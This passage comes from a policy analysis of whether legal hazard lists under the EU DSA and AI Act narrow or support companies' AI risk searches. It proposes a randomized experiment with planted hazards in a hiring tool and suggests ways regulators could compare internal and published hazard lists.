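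Without the law, companies might search even less. The Knight-Georgetown Institute credits the DSA with making major platforms assess and report on these risks for the first time, and CSET considers the EU code's minimum standard far more demanding than current industry practice. But some of the work predates the DSA. Google reused risk statements from its human rights assessments, and Bernard could not tell how much of Meta's risk measurement was new. The DSA's effect on reporting is therefore clearer than its effect on the search for hazards.

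Legal requirements probably make some companies consider hazards they would otherwise have ignored. There is little evidence that these requirements stop companies from looking for other hazards, but public documents would be unlikely to show this. Telling the two effects apart requires knowing which hazards assessors thought of before they wrote their reports.

### An experiment with and without the list

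A researcher could measure how many hazards each team misses by planting 20 in the design and records of a tool that ranks job applicants, then asking many teams to assess it. Ten of the hazards would follow directly from the AI Act, such as unrepresentative training data, and the other ten would not, such as two versions of the model scoring applicants for the same post, or a preference for CVs written by the tool's own language model.

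She would randomly assign the teams to three groups. One would get the 40 risk sources that Schnitzer and colleagues derived from the Act, another an equally long list from research on AI harms, and the third no list. The research list would show whether an effect comes from the law or from having a list at all.

Every team would have the same amount of time and keep dated working notes that only the researcher could read. Each team would then write a report that it expected a regulator to see. Judges who did not know which list a team had used would count the planted hazards in the notes and the report, along with any real hazards the researcher had not thought of.

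| Effect of the legal list | Working notes, compared with teams that had no list | Final reports |
|---|---|---|
| It narrows the search | Fewer hazards from outside the Act | Fewer hazards from outside the Act |
| It shapes only the report | About as many hazards from outside the Act | Fewer hazards from outside the Act |
| It supports the search | More hazards overall, and no fewer from outside the Act | More hazards overall |

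The study would have to be fairly large. If the number of outside hazards that teams find has a standard deviation of 1.5, the researcher would need about 36 teams in each of the three groups, or 108 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one hazard between two groups. Using individual assessors would require fewer people, but many companies assess risks in teams, and colleagues may remind one another of hazards that a person working alone would miss.

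An experiment lasting a day or two would also lack the pressure of a release date and the influence of company lawyers, so researchers could study real assessments as well. The European risk management standard will include example hazards. Before it is published, researchers could ask providers to submit their current hazard lists in confidence, then compare these with the lists the same providers produce a year after publication. The comparison would need to include some providers that do not use the standard, since lists may also change as people learn more about AI.

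The Commission could check directly whether large platforms find more hazards than they report. Article 67 of the DSA allows it to request information, so it could ask for the internal lists from which a platform prepared its published assessment. Hazards that appear only in those lists would be ones the company had found and chosen not to report.
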